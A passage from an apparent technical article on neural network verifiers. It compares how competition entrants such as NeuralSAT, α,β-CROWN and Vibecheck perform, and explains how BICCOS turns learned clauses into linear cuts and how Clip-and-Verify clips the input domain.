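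Vibecheck overtook every tool but one by combining mostly known methods well, so NeuralSAT's deficit could come largely from implementation details unrelated to DPLL(T). Vibecheck's developers do not mention SMT-style clause learning, so its success also suggests that a verifier can rank near the top without it.

SuperSimple, a more basic entrant, proved 544 properties in 2026 without any case splits. It tries to find a counterexample and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN once each to the whole query. On a malware classification benchmark, it proved 120 properties, the same number as NeuralSAT and one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On queries like these, which need no search, N is 1, so neither learned clauses nor large batches can help.

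### Clauses become cuts

While NeuralSAT was adopting batches from bound-propagation verifiers, α,β-CROWN gained a form of learning from conflicts. In 2024 its developers added BICCOS (branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening). A cut is an extra linear inequality that removes false solutions from a relaxation but keeps every real counterexample. BICCOS derives its cuts from subproblems that the search has already closed.

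The idea is easy to state with a variable for each neuron that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the search closes a state in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. A SAT solver would learn a clause that forbids this combination. The corresponding cut is

a1 + a2 + (1 − a3) ≤ 2.

The clause and the cut are equivalent when all values are 0 or 1, but they differ when the relaxation allows values in between. The clause has no effect until the search has fixed two of the three phases to match the closed state, whereas the cut can act before any split. For example, the cut excludes a1 = 0.9, a2 = 0.9 and a3 = 0.1, for which the left side is 2.7.

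A cut also suits a GPU better than a clause does. Bound propagation can add the cut to a linear bound with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does with split constraints, and then adjust the multiplier by gradient descent. The GPU can apply the same matrix operations to every state in a batch, without following chains of implications.

Long cuts have the same weakness as long clauses. In the running example, the query is whether x5 can reach 0.05. Suppose the search has ruled out x3 and x4 both being active. The cut a3 + a4 ≤ 1 leaves the LP bound on x5 at 0, because the relaxation can choose a3 = 0 and a4 = 0.5. Since x4 alone caused the conflict, the shorter cut a4 ≤ 0 is also valid, and it lowers the bound to −1.

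In constraint strengthening, BICCOS tries dropping phases from a cut and checks whether the bounds still close the subproblem without them. This gives it something close to an explanation, even though the bounding method does not produce explanations itself.

In the report by Brix and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says that BICCOS makes cuts practical for large networks because it does not need an external mixed-integer solver. The team gives no figures there for how many states or how much time the cuts save. α,β-CROWN came first that year, but the team had also improved its splitting rules and GPU use, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the cuts.

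### Clipping the domain

The next addition, Clip-and-Verify, brought in another idea familiar from constraint solvers, the clipping of the input region that settled the running example without a split. Its developers report, in a figure reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that clipping can reduce both the size of the problem and the total running time by more than 50 per cent on properties about Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state. If "size" here means the number of subproblems, the two reductions fit the formula T = N·t / B with t, the time per state, almost unchanged, so the clipping itself adds little work.

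The figure comes from the team that built the method and covers one type of problem. The 2026 results on the flight-controller benchmark, which also concerns Lyapunov stability, are consistent with the figure but do not isolate the effect. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved all 68 properties that hold and found the 12 counterexamples, while PyRAT found eight counterexamples and proved none of the properties. The network has 275 parameters, so its size cannot explain the difficulty.
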